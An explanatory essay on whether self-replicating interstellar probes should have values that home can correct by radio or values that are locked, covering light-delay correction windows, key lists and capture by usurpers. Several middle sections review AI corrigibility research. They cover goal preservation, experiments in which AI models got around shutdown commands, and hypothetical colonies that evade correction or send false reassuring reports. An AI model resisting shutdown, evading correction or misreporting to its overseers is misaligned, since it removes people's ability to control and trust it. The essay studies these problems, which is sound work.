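# Correctable or locked values in interstellar seeds and colonies

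## Interstellar seeds and the delay of light

An interstellar seed is an automated craft that could fly to another star, land on an asteroid or moon there, and build a settlement using local rock, ice and starlight. It could also build more seeds to send to further stars. Nobody has made one. Scientists have discussed the idea since the 1970s, mostly in arguments about why we have found no alien machines in our solar system. They usually call such craft self-replicating probes, or von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how a machine could copy itself. The second name is a bad one, because Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever described an interstellar version. Home is the civilization that launches the first seeds, or the authority that governs it. A colony is what a seed builds at its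 destination, along with whatever minds or machines run it.

Home has to set a seed's goals before launch and may later regret them. The builders must decide whether to let home change those goals by radio or make that impossible, because they have to specify what the seed's receiver is allowed to alter.

### Why small machines and not ships full of people

The physicist Frank Tipler made self-copying probes famous in 1980 with his paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist", whose history the interstellar-flight blog Centauri Dreams tells in *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). He argued that building a separate probe for each of a hundred billion stars would be unaffordable, but that if probes can copy themselves from local material, a species needs to build only enough to make sure that one succeeds in another solar system. The copies then spread "with no further expense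 to the original species", as Tipler wrote in a passage that Centauri Dreams reprints in *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). He thought such probes could fill the galaxy in 300 million years, a small part of its age, and because nobody has seen one, he concluded that there are no intelligent beings elsewhere.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to that conclusion in 1983, arguing that a prudent civilization would never build machines whose copying errors might turn them against their makers. The economic argument largely survived the dispute. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) restates that self-replication shifts the expense of exploration from home to the mission itself.

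Crewed ships also do badly by the same measures. Ornstein noted in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982) that Tipler replaced the human-like settlers of earlier writers with machines because such settlers would be costly to keep alive and would die easily. Armstrong and Sandberg concede in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a ship with couples, life support and an onboard factory would also count as a self-copying system, but it would weigh thousands of tons, accelerate poorly and bring many social problems. People might still live at the destination. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Space governance*, raises the possibility that probes could carry what they need to run or recreate human minds digitally. Wiley goes further, saying that if a civilization's people are already computer programs, explorers and settlers travel on the same ship.

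Robert Freitas did the first serious engineering study of an interstellar seed in 1980, starting from an existing design for a fusion-powered starship and adding everything it would need to reproduce. His seed would weigh 443 tons and carry mining robots, chemical processors, fabricators and a computer with six spare copies of its own blueprint. On arrival it would build more of itself, doubling every 53.7 years, until it became a factory large enough to build complete starships of 107,000 tons each, before fuel. Copying the whole craft would take about 500 years, largely because the fuel is slow to collect.

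Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treat Freitas's machine as the heavy end of the range, with an upper bound of about 500 tons, and work mainly with a payload of 30 grams. They support the smaller figure with a comparison to biology. An acorn can weigh one gram, and it is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a very large factory for making acorns. Data adds little weight, since the blueprints and controlling software should fit into a few grams at the storage density of DNA.

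Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram seed. "Eternity in Six Hours" is an exercise in what it calls exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows. It assumes that humans can eventually copy whatever nature does and automate whatever they can do, and then examines what it would take to send a seed to every galaxy that one could ever reach.

The hard part is stopping. A fixed launcher, such as a long magnetic gun, can supply the push at the start, but the craft has to carry its own brakes. To bring 30 grams to rest from half the speed of light, a fission rocket needs a starting mass of about 31 tonnes, a million times the payload. Next comes dust. At 99% of light speed a grain of one and a half billionths of a gram hits like a grenade, so the plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, and two at the lower speeds. Then there is the expansion of the universe, which carries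 distant galaxies away and leaves slower probes with fewer targets. For power, the authors would take the planet Mercury apart, in about 31 years, and turn half of it into mirrors and collectors around the Sun. With a third of the sunlight converted to useful power and half of that reaching the probes, the launches need the collectors' whole output for these periods:

| Braking engine | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass, 30 g payload | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
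|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The last column matters more than the six hours in the title. Even if nobody ever shrinks a seed below Freitas's size, one solar system could still start the expansion in less time than has passed since farming began. "Eternity in Six Hours" identifies dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points in its case. If large dust grains were ten times as common as it assumes, anything beyond our local group of galaxies would be hard to reach. It also suggests that dust inside the Milky Way might force home to set up a few launch sites outside the galaxy. Sandberg later described the calculation as an existence proof, which seems right, because it finds no physical obstacle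 but doesn't predict when the expansion would happen.

If it is even roughly right, the goals of a great many colonies could depend on whoever is in charge during one short stretch of history. 80,000 Hours worries about this because many probes could leave at once, and the decisions behind them could be hard to reverse.

### What a light-year does to a question

Nothing travels faster than light, and the energy needed to accelerate a mass shows why. Bringing a mass *m* to speed *v* takes (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At half of light speed, this is about 15% of the energy the mass would release if it were completely converted. At 99% it is six times that energy, at 99.99% seventy times, and it grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*. A formula in *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) shows that even a civilization that turned everything it owned into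 energy to push a single probe could not bring it to light speed.

Radio waves and laser light have no mass and travel at exactly *c*, so they are the fastest signals there are. Physicists doubt that anyone will find a faster one, partly because relativity implies that observers moving past each other would disagree about whether a faster-than-light signal left before it arrived. A sender could use two such signals to receive a reply before asking the question. Sandberg excludes faster-than-light travel from the report for this reason.

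A light-year is the distance light covers in a year, about 9.46 trillion kilometres. According to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and 4.24 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun. A question and its answer take twice as long, so anyone on Earth who asked a colony at Proxima for news would wait about eight and a half years, and the news would be more than four years old when it arrived. At 10 light-years the wait is 20 years.

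Engineers already face a mild version of this problem. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, reached a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026. It had stopped sending data four days earlier. "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft," said the project manager, Suzanne Dodd (Foust, *Light-day journey*, 2026). The team was still looking for the cause on 27 November (Tangermann, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, 2026).

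An earlier fault on Voyager 1 shows that a correction at a distance can work. In November 2023 a failed memory chip corrupted about 3% of one onboard computer's memory. Engineers moved the affected code, some of it 46 years old, to undamaged memory, sent the fix across 24 billion kilometres, and waited 45 hours to learn whether it had worked. Readable data came back on 20 April 2024, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026). Five months is long enough for about 80 such exchanges, which would take 1,600 years at a distance of 10 light-years.

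Voyager also had an advantage that a working seed would lack. It coasted while it waited and did nothing irreversible, so the engineers could take their time. A seed that has landed is digging, building and perhaps launching. If a colony is 1,000 light-years away, an exchange with home takes 2,000 years. At Freitas's doubling time of 53.7 years, the colony's factory could double 37 times in that period, if it kept growing and the material held out. That is more than a hundred-billion-fold increase, so a colony that asked about a workshop could have an industry with the mass of a fair-sized asteroid by the time the answer arrived.

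So a seed has to act on what it carries. Its builders can write orders for the situations they foresee, but for the rest it needs values, meaning the goals and prohibitions that determine what a seed or colony does when no order applies. In a machine, the word "values" implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. Suppose a seed lands near a star 10 light-years away and finds microbes under the ice of the only moon with usable water, and its orders don't cover microbes. It could ask home and wait 20 years for an answer, mine around the microbes, or mine through them. Its values determine even whether it asks, since a seed with a strong enough goal of growing would not stop. They also determine how much of the system it uses up, how many further seeds it launches, what minds it runs and how it treats them, and what it does when somebody else's craft arrives.

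Advice from home might also stop coming. Wiley points out that self-replicating probes can continue their mission even if the society that sent them dies. A colony could keep following its values for a very long time after anyone at home remembers choosing them.

### The choice at launch

A seed that leaves home in 2200 for a star 10 light-years away, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, lands in 2300. That speed is about 1,800 times Voyager 1's and well below the speeds in Armstrong and Sandberg's table. Unless medicine greatly extends lifespans, everybody who approved the launch will be dead by then, and their successors may regret the instructions it was given. A seed launched on the same terms in 1926 would be landing about now, carrying the opinions of 1926 on empire, eugenics and who should vote.

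Light makes the trip in ten years, so for most of the century home can send a message that overtakes the seed. Whether the message has any effect depends on a choice the builders make before 2200. They can make the seed correctable, so that an authorized message can change its values after launch, or locked, so that neither later messages nor the colony's own choices can change them.

Suppose a seed leaves in 2200 with orders to turn every moon it finds into factories, and by 2240 people at home have come to think this is a terrible idea for moons with life. A correctable seed accepts the new instruction and the microbes survive, while a locked seed builds the factories anyway. Suppose instead that in 2240 a faction the people of 2200 would have fought with everything they had takes over the government, including the transmitter and codes, and sends the seed new values. The correctable seed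 accepts these too, because nothing in the message shows that its senders are usurpers. The locked seed keeps the goals of 2200, both good and bad.

Home could try to escape the dilemma by waiting until it is sure of its values. Waiting sometimes causes no delay in arrival. Sandberg calculates that a later, faster ship arrives first if *L*/*v*₁ > *d* + *L*/*v*₂, where *L* is the distance, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the earlier and later ships, and *d* is the delay. For a star 10 light-years away, a ship travelling at a fifth of light speed overtakes one travelling at a tenth if it leaves less than 50 years later. But Sandberg was modelling a race between groups, in which the side with fewer resources has a reason to launch early and in secret because it loses if everyone waits until the technology is mature. Armstrong and Sandberg list others who might not wait, including groups that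 want to escape whoever is dominant at home, so the seeds that leave may well come from people in a hurry.

Interstellar seeds are a long way off. The two Voyagers are still the only probes in interstellar space, according to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026), and neither can build anything. The summary of *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* describes work on self-replication as being at the stage of trying to 3D-print whole robotic machines from extraterrestrial materials.

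The literature on the choice between correctable and locked values consists of a few physics papers, some forum exchanges and a handful of think-tank essays. 80,000 Hours counts 400 to 500 people working directly on space governance and thinks that fewer than five of them study it with the very long term in mind. Its profile lists as an open question what rules should cover instructions to automated spacecraft after they have left Earth. The physics papers mostly don't discuss the choice. Armstrong and Sandberg mention it in one sentence while discussing why the sky looks empty. They say a single decision-maker could have set the programming of an alien civilization's probes, which could then remain unchangeable, but they don't ask whether that would have been wise.

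## What "correctable" and "locked" mean

Some designs are neither correctable nor locked. If a colony's machines debate ethics among themselves, act on their conclusions and ignore messages from home, no message can correct their values. But those values aren't locked either, because locked values are ones that neither messages nor the colony's own choices can change.

"Correctable" and "locked" describe the whole craft. Software that obeys orders perfectly is useless if the antenna points at the wrong star. The update channel is the whole path a valid instruction travels, from the transmitter at home to the machinery that carries it out, and every part of it must work for a colony to be correctable.

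### Values, change rule and key list

The builders have to decide separately how permanent to make the colony's values, its change rule, and its key list. The values include goals such as turning every moon into factories. The change rule sets what a message must contain before the colony acts on it, and the key list sets who can send such a message.

A colony ten light-years away can check a digital signature, but it can't recognise a president or a parliament. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone with the matching public code can check. The key list is therefore a list of public codes, and under a change rule, the colony might replace any goal when a message carries signatures from three keys out of five.

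Every correctable design locks something. Suppose a colony may drop its change rule, "obey valid messages", whenever doing so would serve its present goals. Its goal is to build factories, and in 2250 a message arrives forbidding them on moons with life. The colony drops the rule and keeps building, so it was never correctable. To make it correctable, the builders have to lock the change rule against the colony's own choices, as firmly as the builders of a locked seed would lock the goal of making factories.

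They also have to decide whether messages may alter the change rule and the key list. Suppose messages may alter both. On 1 March 2240 a faction seizes the transmitter and enough of the keys, and sends every colony new goals, a new key list containing only the faction's codes, and an order to accept no further changes to that list. The lawful government retakes the building on 2 March and immediately transmits a correction. Both signals travel at the speed of light, so a colony ten light-years away receives the faction's message on 1 March 2250 and the correction a day later, when it no longer accepts the government's codes. The same happens at every other colony, whatever its distance, so one day in control at home gives the faction permanent control of the colonies.

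If messages can change only the values, the government's correction works, and the damage is limited to what a colony can do in a day. But the faction may have escaped with copies of three keys and found another dish. If nobody can change the key list, the government can't remove the stolen keys, and the faction can send valid orders for as long as the colonies last. The builders could allow changes to the list under a stricter rule than the one for values, such as all five signatures and a century's wait during which any keyholder may object. They would then have to lock that rule. They can add more levels, but if messages can rewrite the top rule, a usurper who satisfies it once can rewrite everything.

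### Drift, capture and news

A colony's values can change in other ways, and some colonies that take in a lot from home never change their values.

| Colony | What changes its values | Can home still correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable | A message that passes the check | Yes |
| Locked | Nothing, if the lock works | No |
| Self-revising | Its own reasoning, with its builders' permission | Only if it also has a change rule |
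| Drifting | Damage, copying errors, or choices that no authorized process allowed | Only if the change rule has survived |
| Captured | A valid message from people whom the seed's senders would have rejected | Only if better people regain home and the colony still accepts their keys |
| Informed | Nothing, though its beliefs change | No |

"Correctable" and "locked" describe designs, while drift and capture are things that happen to a colony. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warns that a machine that loves books might come to burn them because of a mutation or because a malicious arsonist suggested it. For a colony, the mutation would be drift, and the arsonist's suggestion would be capture if it came over the update channel with valid signatures. The colony could not tell such a message from a correction, since every part of the channel would be working as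 its builders intended.

A change in a machine's goals counts as self-revision if its change rule authorizes the change, and as drift otherwise. Suppose the machines in two colonies come to the view that microbes matter through the same reasoning, but only the first colony's builders wrote "revise your goals when you find good arguments". The change is self-revision in the first colony and drift in the second, even if it is an improvement.

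A colony that updates its facts but never its goals is locked, but home may still influence it a great deal. Suppose its values prohibit harming anything that can feel, and scientists at home discover that mats of microbes on icy moons can feel pain. They send the evidence and the colony stops drilling, although its values have not changed. If its builders had locked in only the goal of making factories, the same evidence would have had no effect. The wording of a locked value therefore determines how much later knowledge, or a lie, can change what the colony does. A faction that controls the transmitter can tell a locked colony that an approaching ship carries plague. To be safe from such lies, the colony would have to check reports for itself or stop listening altogether.

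### Fixed goals with changing methods

A colony with locked values can still change its methods. Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot would look for better search algorithms, more computing power, and money for books and tutors, and would eventually redesign itself completely. But it would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

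A locked colony whose goal is to keep as many minds alive as possible could still swap fusion for starlight, move to another star, or throw out every blueprint it brought from home. But the builders can lock in a method by mistake if they write it down as a goal. A colony with the locked goal "Run the factory in this way" would have to keep doing so long after it had found a better way. If the founders made a moral error in the goal itself, a colony that is free to change its methods will find new and effective ways to pursue that error.

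### Why an agent guards its goals

Omohundro's argument that such machines protect their goals rests on how they plan, not on pride or fear. An agent that plans ranks possible futures by its present goals. If it lets someone change those goals, it will spend the future working for something else, which is usually worse by its present ranking, so it refuses the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in 2012 that certain means, including staying in existence and keeping one's present goals, help with nearly any final goal, so we should expect many kinds of agent to seek them.

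An agent's tendency to protect its goals is not quite enough to lock them, because a rational agent would sometimes change them. Omohundro lists several such cases. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A defeated one would give up some of its goals rather than be destroyed. He also reports Carl Shulman's suggestion that an agent might give itself a real taste for revenge, and let its enemies see it, in order to deter them. A colony facing a stronger neighbour could find itself in any of these positions. An agent that merely protects its goals would make the change, but a locked colony by definition can't, so its builders have to rule out even the changes of value that its own values recommend.

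The argument that agents will protect their goals is a warning to the builders of a correctable seed, since a colony that guards its goals will treat a correction from home as an attack. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) finds a gap in the similar claim that agents will resist being switched off. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so it might accept being switched off even if staying on would help with each of its other goals. The argument about goal protection has the same gap, because a colony that cares enough about home's judgement will have accepting a correction as one of its goals.

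Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. He explains that the dog prefers unconditionally to eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner has asked. A seed could have values of that form, such as "make factories unless told otherwise". But a dog that knows it will obey may also learn to eat where it can't hear its owner. Elliott Thornley, whose work Thorstad sets out, proved that under six assumptions an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. The easiest way for a colony to avoid a shutdown command is to turn its dish away from home. People at home might never find out, because the colony could keep sending reports that all is well.

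Experiments on real systems settle little. Thorstad reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in two of them, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted 72% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. These experiments tested whether models would let a task be interrupted, but not whether they would accept new goals.

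### Obedience has to be inherited

AI researchers call the willingness to accept correction corrigibility, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out what it requires in *Corrigibility* (2015). Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, had earlier worked out with Sandberg how to send seeds to other galaxies, but the paper is about AI systems on Earth and doesn't mention spacecraft.

On its account, a corrigible agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and it tends to repair broken safety equipment or at least report the fault. When it modifies itself, it preserves their ability to correct it, and it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

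The condition about new agents matters most for seeds, since their purpose is to build other machines. The factory, the mining robots, the computer that runs the colony in its third century and every seed the colony launches are all new agents. A message from home has to work on whichever of them are running when it arrives.

Soares and colleagues tried to meet these conditions in a small mathematical model. An agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It scores outcomes one way if nobody presses the button and another way, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. When the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will use resources to keep people away from the button. When it is too high, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose.

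Armstrong's remedy was to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Let *N*(*a*) be the score the agent expects from an action *a* if nobody presses the button, and *S*(*a*) the score it expects if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives an extra *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*). Its total is then *S*(*a*) + *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*) = *N*(*a*), the same as without a press. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing or causing a press, and it still shuts down when told to.

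But *S*(*a*) has dropped out of the sum, so the agent has no reason to build obedient successors. In an invented example, a colony can launch a seed with a command receiver, for a score of 100, or leave the receiver off to save weight, for a score of 100.1. If a correction comes, the seed with the receiver obeys and scores 0, while the seed without it can't obey and scores −1,000. The scheme then adds 100 to the first score and 1,100.1 to the second. Whether or not a correction comes, the colony gets 100 with the receiver and 100.1 without it, so it leaves the receiver off. Raising the penalty to a million changes nothing, because the compensation rises with it. Soares and colleagues proved the general result that such an agent will not accept even the slightest loss to keep its successors obedient.

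They found another fault. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the agent's button on tails, it expects 10, because the button now goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. A colony with this flaw would arrange to be corrected whenever things went badly.

Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors but makes the agent act on false beliefs. Keeping successors obedient competes with pursuing the agent's goal, so somebody has to decide how much of the goal to give up. "Whatever it takes" is a bad answer, because an agent could spend its resources checking over and over that it could still shut down. On a 30-gram seed, even a receiver would take up a noticeable share of the mass.

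Later researchers have made more progress by using goal protection instead of working against it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent whose reward function includes its shutdown behaviour. The agent has an incentive to protect that function, so any successor it builds inherits the behaviour. The result depends on several conditions, including some care in the agent's physical design.

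In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that one design meets all the 2015 conditions in a formal off-switch game. The agent has five values in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its job. Its obedience depends on these values being locked in, so every agent it creates inherits them, and a penalty discourages it from changing them or persuading anyone else to.

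The proof for agents that build other agents requires each safety value to outweigh anything the agent could gain or lose in all later rounds of the game combined. The fourth value carries less than a quarter of the total weight, so this condition can hold only if the agent counts each round for less than a ninth as much as the one before. A colony that cared so little about the future would have little reason to launch anything. Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent that an intruder might have altered, whether it will ever misbehave. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and an agent could prove itself safe over that period in a fixed number of exchanges with an inspector. For a colony ten light-years away, each exchange would take 20 years.

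### Three hard cases

Suppose the founders, out of modesty, tell their seed to do "whatever our descendants decide". If this means that the colony must obey any message signed with the descendants' keys, the colony is correctable, but the founders have locked in a definition of "descendants". The faction of 1 March 2240 would probably qualify, since usurpers are usually descendants too.

The order could also mean that the colony should work out what the descendants want and do that. Then a message from home is only evidence, and the colony may decide that its own estimate is better. Soares and colleagues describe an agent of this sort that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist being turned off by people who wanted it to stop drugging everyone. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows formally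 that a system that learns human values may not obey a shutdown command if its model of those values is wrong. So a seed that is uncertain about its goals and trying to learn them may still be impossible to correct.

A seed could instead carry a digital copy of its founders' minds and consult it. If the colony starts a fresh copy from storage for each question, the answers will reflect new facts but the attitudes of 2200, and the values are very nearly locked. If it lets one copy run for a thousand years, the copied founders can change their minds, and the colony is self-revising. Unless the founders also told the copy to obey home, neither arrangement is correctable, because the copy can take advice by radio but decides what to do with it. A usurper would then gain nothing by stealing keys at home, but would gain a great deal by controlling what the copy sees and hears inside the colony.

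The last case is a seed that accepts new prohibitions but no new permissions. In 2240, home can forbid mining on moons with life, but it can never authorize anything that the seed's original orders ruled out. This half-correctable design is attractive because a usurper apparently can't order an atrocity. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) instead describes a fixed guardian on every craft that still accepts policy changes from legitimate authorities.

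Under a one-way rule, mistaken bans accumulate because the colony can't lift them. If the signs of life turn out to be ordinary chemistry, lifting the ban would be a new permission, and the colony must refuse it. New prohibitions can also be harmful. "Do not interfere with arriving ships" would let whoever arrives take over the colony. "Do nothing except build weapons" is a command phrased as a ban, and "never again obey the other four keys" would give the one remaining key sole control. To keep such messages out, the builders would have to decide in advance what counts as a prohibition, and lock that definition too.

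## How a correction overtakes a probe in flight

A correctable seed can act only on messages that reach it in time. A ban on mining moons with life, for example, does no good if it arrives after the drills have finished. Home therefore needs to know the correction window, which is the period after launch when it can send a message that will arrive before a given event, such as the landing.

### The overtaking formula

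Measure speed as a fraction of light speed, distance in light-years, and time in years on home's clocks. A probe leaves at speed *v*, so after *t* years it has covered *vt* light-years. If home sends a message *T* years after the launch, the message has by then been travelling for *t* − *T* years and has covered *t* − *T* light-years. It catches the probe when the two distances are equal:

*vt* = *t* − *T*, so *t* = *T*/(1 − *v*).

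Suppose the probe travels at 90% of light speed and home sends a correction after one year, when the probe is 0.9 light-years away. The message gains 0.1 light-years on the probe each year, so it takes nine years to catch up, reaching the probe in year 10, nine light-years from home. If the destination is 10 light-years away, the probe still has 1.1 years of flight left. If it is eight light-years away, the probe lands about 0.1 years before the message arrives.

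A probe bound for a star at distance *D* lands after *D*/*v* years. The message arrives first if *T*/(1 − *v*) is no more than *D*/*v*, which means that

*T* ≤ *D*(1/*v* − 1).

The correction window for the landing is *D*/*v* − *D*, the probe's travel time minus light's. Sandberg's formula for a fast ship overtaking a slow one gives the same answer if the fast ship moves at the speed of light.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Flight time to a star 10 light-years away | Window, Proxima (4.24 light-years) | Window, 10 light-years | Window, Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light-years) |
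|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 38 years | 90 years | 22.5 million years |
| 50% | 20 years | 4.2 years | 10 years | 2.5 million years |
| 90% | 11.1 years | 172 days | 1.1 years | 278,000 years |
| 99% | 10.1 years | 16 days | 37 days | 25,000 years |

The window for sending a correction that reaches a probe before it arrives is longer for more distant targets and shorter for faster probes. Every year a faster engine cuts from the trip also comes off the window. A probe sent to the star 10 light-years away at 90% of light speed instead of 50% arrives 8.9 years sooner, so people at home have 8.9 fewer years to reconsider. At 99.99% of light speed, the window is only 250 years even for a probe to Andromeda. A group racing a rival would want the fastest probe it could build, which would leave its successors the least time to correct it.

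The formula assumes a constant speed. A real probe needs time to speed up and brake, so it arrives a little later and home has slightly longer to send a correction. For galaxies far beyond Andromeda, the expansion of the universe also matters, because messages sent from home after a certain date would never reach them.

At the speeds engineers can manage now, home can send a correction at almost any point in the flight and it will reach the probe before the probe arrives. During the repair of Voyager 1 in 2024, a command took 22.5 hours to reach the spacecraft, according to NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*. Voyager travels at 17 kilometres per second, so it moved another 1.4 million kilometres in that time, which added less than five seconds to the command's journey. In *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, the astronomer Bailer-Jones (2026) considers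 a probe that could reach Proxima in 50 years. It would have to travel at 8.5% of light speed, far faster than any present engine could manage, and home would still have about 46 years to send a message that arrived before it did.

### Answering a probe that asks

A correction that responds to something the probe has found takes longer than an unprompted one, because the news must first travel home. A report that the probe sends *s* years after launch reaches home in year *s*(1 + *v*). If home replies at once, the reply reaches the probe in year *s*(1 + *v*)/(1 − *v*), by the overtaking formula. The probe must therefore send its report within the first (1 − *v*)/(1 + *v*) of the flight to get a reply before landing.

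A probe travelling at 10% of light speed to a star 10 light-years away can send a question home during the first 82 years of its 100-year trip and get the answer before it arrives. At 50% of light speed, it can do this only in the first 6.7 years of a 20-year trip. At 90%, it has the first seven months of an 11-year trip, and at 99%, only the first 18 days. A probe will presumably learn most about its destination as it gets close, so a fast probe will discover the most important surprises too late to get answers about them before it arrives.

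### What the probe hears

The overtaking formula also explains why signals reach a receding probe stretched out. Suppose home sends a pulse every second to a probe moving at 90% of light speed. Each pulse has farther to travel than the one before, so by home's clocks the pulses reach the probe 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 seconds apart. At this speed the probe's clocks run slow by a factor of 2.3, so 4.4 seconds pass on board between pulses. The crests of a light wave spread out in the same way, so the received frequency falls to 0.23 of the original, or to 0.07 at 99% of light speed.

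Light that home sends at a wavelength of one micrometre, just beyond visible red, therefore arrives at 4.4 micrometres on the slower of these probes and at 14 on the faster. Home could compensate by transmitting at a shorter wavelength, but only up to a point. For the probe at 99% of light speed to receive one micrometre, home would have to send extreme ultraviolet light, and the gas between the stars is very opaque to it, according to the review *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026). The received power also drops, to about a nineteenth at 90% and a two-hundredth at 99%, because fewer photons arrive each second and each carries less energy.

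Stretching also means that the probe receives only a small part of home's history during the flight. On the 10-light-year trip at 90% of light speed, 11.1 years pass at home and 4.8 on board, but the probe receives only 1.1 years of broadcasts. If it leaves at the start of 2200, it lands in early 2211 with news from early 2201. Once it has stopped, the broadcasts arrive at normal speed, but the colony stays 10 years behind. A correction sent in 2202 can't reach the seed before it lands, and neither can an order from a usurper who seizes the transmitter that year.

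### Listening on the way

Designers of small interstellar probes have planned for messages from Earth mostly at the start of the trip. *Challenges in Scientific Data Communication from Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2018) proposes a link just after launch, while the probe is close and the signal is strong, to correct its course and tell it how far to shift its transmitter's wavelength. Because the probe's speed is constant from then on, one wavelength adjustment may be enough. Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System*, plan a swarm of a thousand gram-scale probes that would fly to Proxima at a fifth of light speed. Earth would track the probes on the way out and send them their positions. Neither plan provides for sending new goals later in the flight, though at that speed a message sent up to 17 years after launch would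 reach a probe before it arrived at Proxima.

A later message would need a receiver that works in flight. The power that reaches it, as Bailer-Jones explains, is roughly *P*·*A*₁·*A*₂/(*λ*²*r*²), where *P* is the transmitter's power, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the areas of transmitter and receiver, *λ* is the wavelength and *r* is the distance. A large transmitter at home can therefore make up for a tiny receiver. A one-megawatt laser is about the strongest that can now run for long. If it shone at one micrometre through a 10-metre telescope, a stationary receiver 10 centimetres wide and 10 light-years away would collect about 350 photons per second. One moving away at 90% of light speed would collect about 80 per second by its own clock. At one bit per photon, the moving receiver would take about ten minutes to receive a thousand-word instruction. This ignores losses, error correction and the glare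 of the Sun, which would appear right beside the laser, but even if they slowed the link a hundredfold, the instruction would take less than a day to receive.

Listening adds wear and drag. The Proxima probes fly edge-on to limit damage from gas and dust, and have to turn to use their main link with Earth. Eubanks and colleagues calculate that a day spent turned this way slows a probe by 345 metres per second, which would make it about an hour late over a 20-year flight. That delay matters for a swarm, which has to stay together, but would matter little for a lone seed.

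### Building a receiver and waiting

A seed could instead fly without a receiver and build one after landing, but it would miss any transmission that had already passed. *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (Hippke, Leyland and Learned, 2017) compares a beam to a live television broadcast and a craft carrying data to a letter waiting in a mailbox. Home would have to keep repeating each correction. If a seed travels 10 light-years at 90% of light speed and then spends five years building its receiver, it can receive only what home transmits at least 6.1 years after launch. It would miss a correction sent only once, in the first year, by a government that then fell.

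A colony can build better receivers than a seed can carry. A star's gravity bends passing light to a focus, and Hippke and colleagues calculate that a metre-sized telescope there would collect as much light as a 75-kilometre dish. The Sun's focus begins 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, more than three times the distance Voyager 1 has covered in 49 years. So a young colony would probably start with an ordinary telescope.

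Each year a seed waits before it digs or copies itself gives home another year to send a correction before each later step. A seed that reaches the 10-light-year star at 99% of light speed and then waits 20 years gives home 20 years and 37 days instead of 37 days, and it can also get an answer to its first report from the ground. At the doubling rate of Freitas's factory, the delay leaves the colony only 23% smaller at any later date than it would have been. At 1,000 light-years, waiting for an answer takes 2,000 years, and a colony that waited that long could lose its system to anyone who didn't.

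The builders also have to decide what the colony should do if it hears nothing. If it goes ahead, a broken receiver makes it uncorrectable. If it waits for permission, anyone who silences home can stop every colony, and colonies whose home has died wait forever. With a fixed time limit on the wait, silence from home only delays a colony, but a broken receiver still makes it uncorrectable. Listening also has dangers, which are part of the case for locked values. A colony that launches seeds while it waits for advice puts more craft beyond home's reach.

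### Carrying a mind or beaming one

A correction could be an entire AI rather than a new prohibition. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, suggest transmitting an AI to a probe's star system if AI at home is advancing quickly enough to make the one on board obsolete. Engineers already update software on spacecraft, and an AI sent this way would travel at light speed, gather experience at one star, and then return home or move on to a probe at another. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) liked the idea but pointed out that it depends on solving the bandwidth problem.

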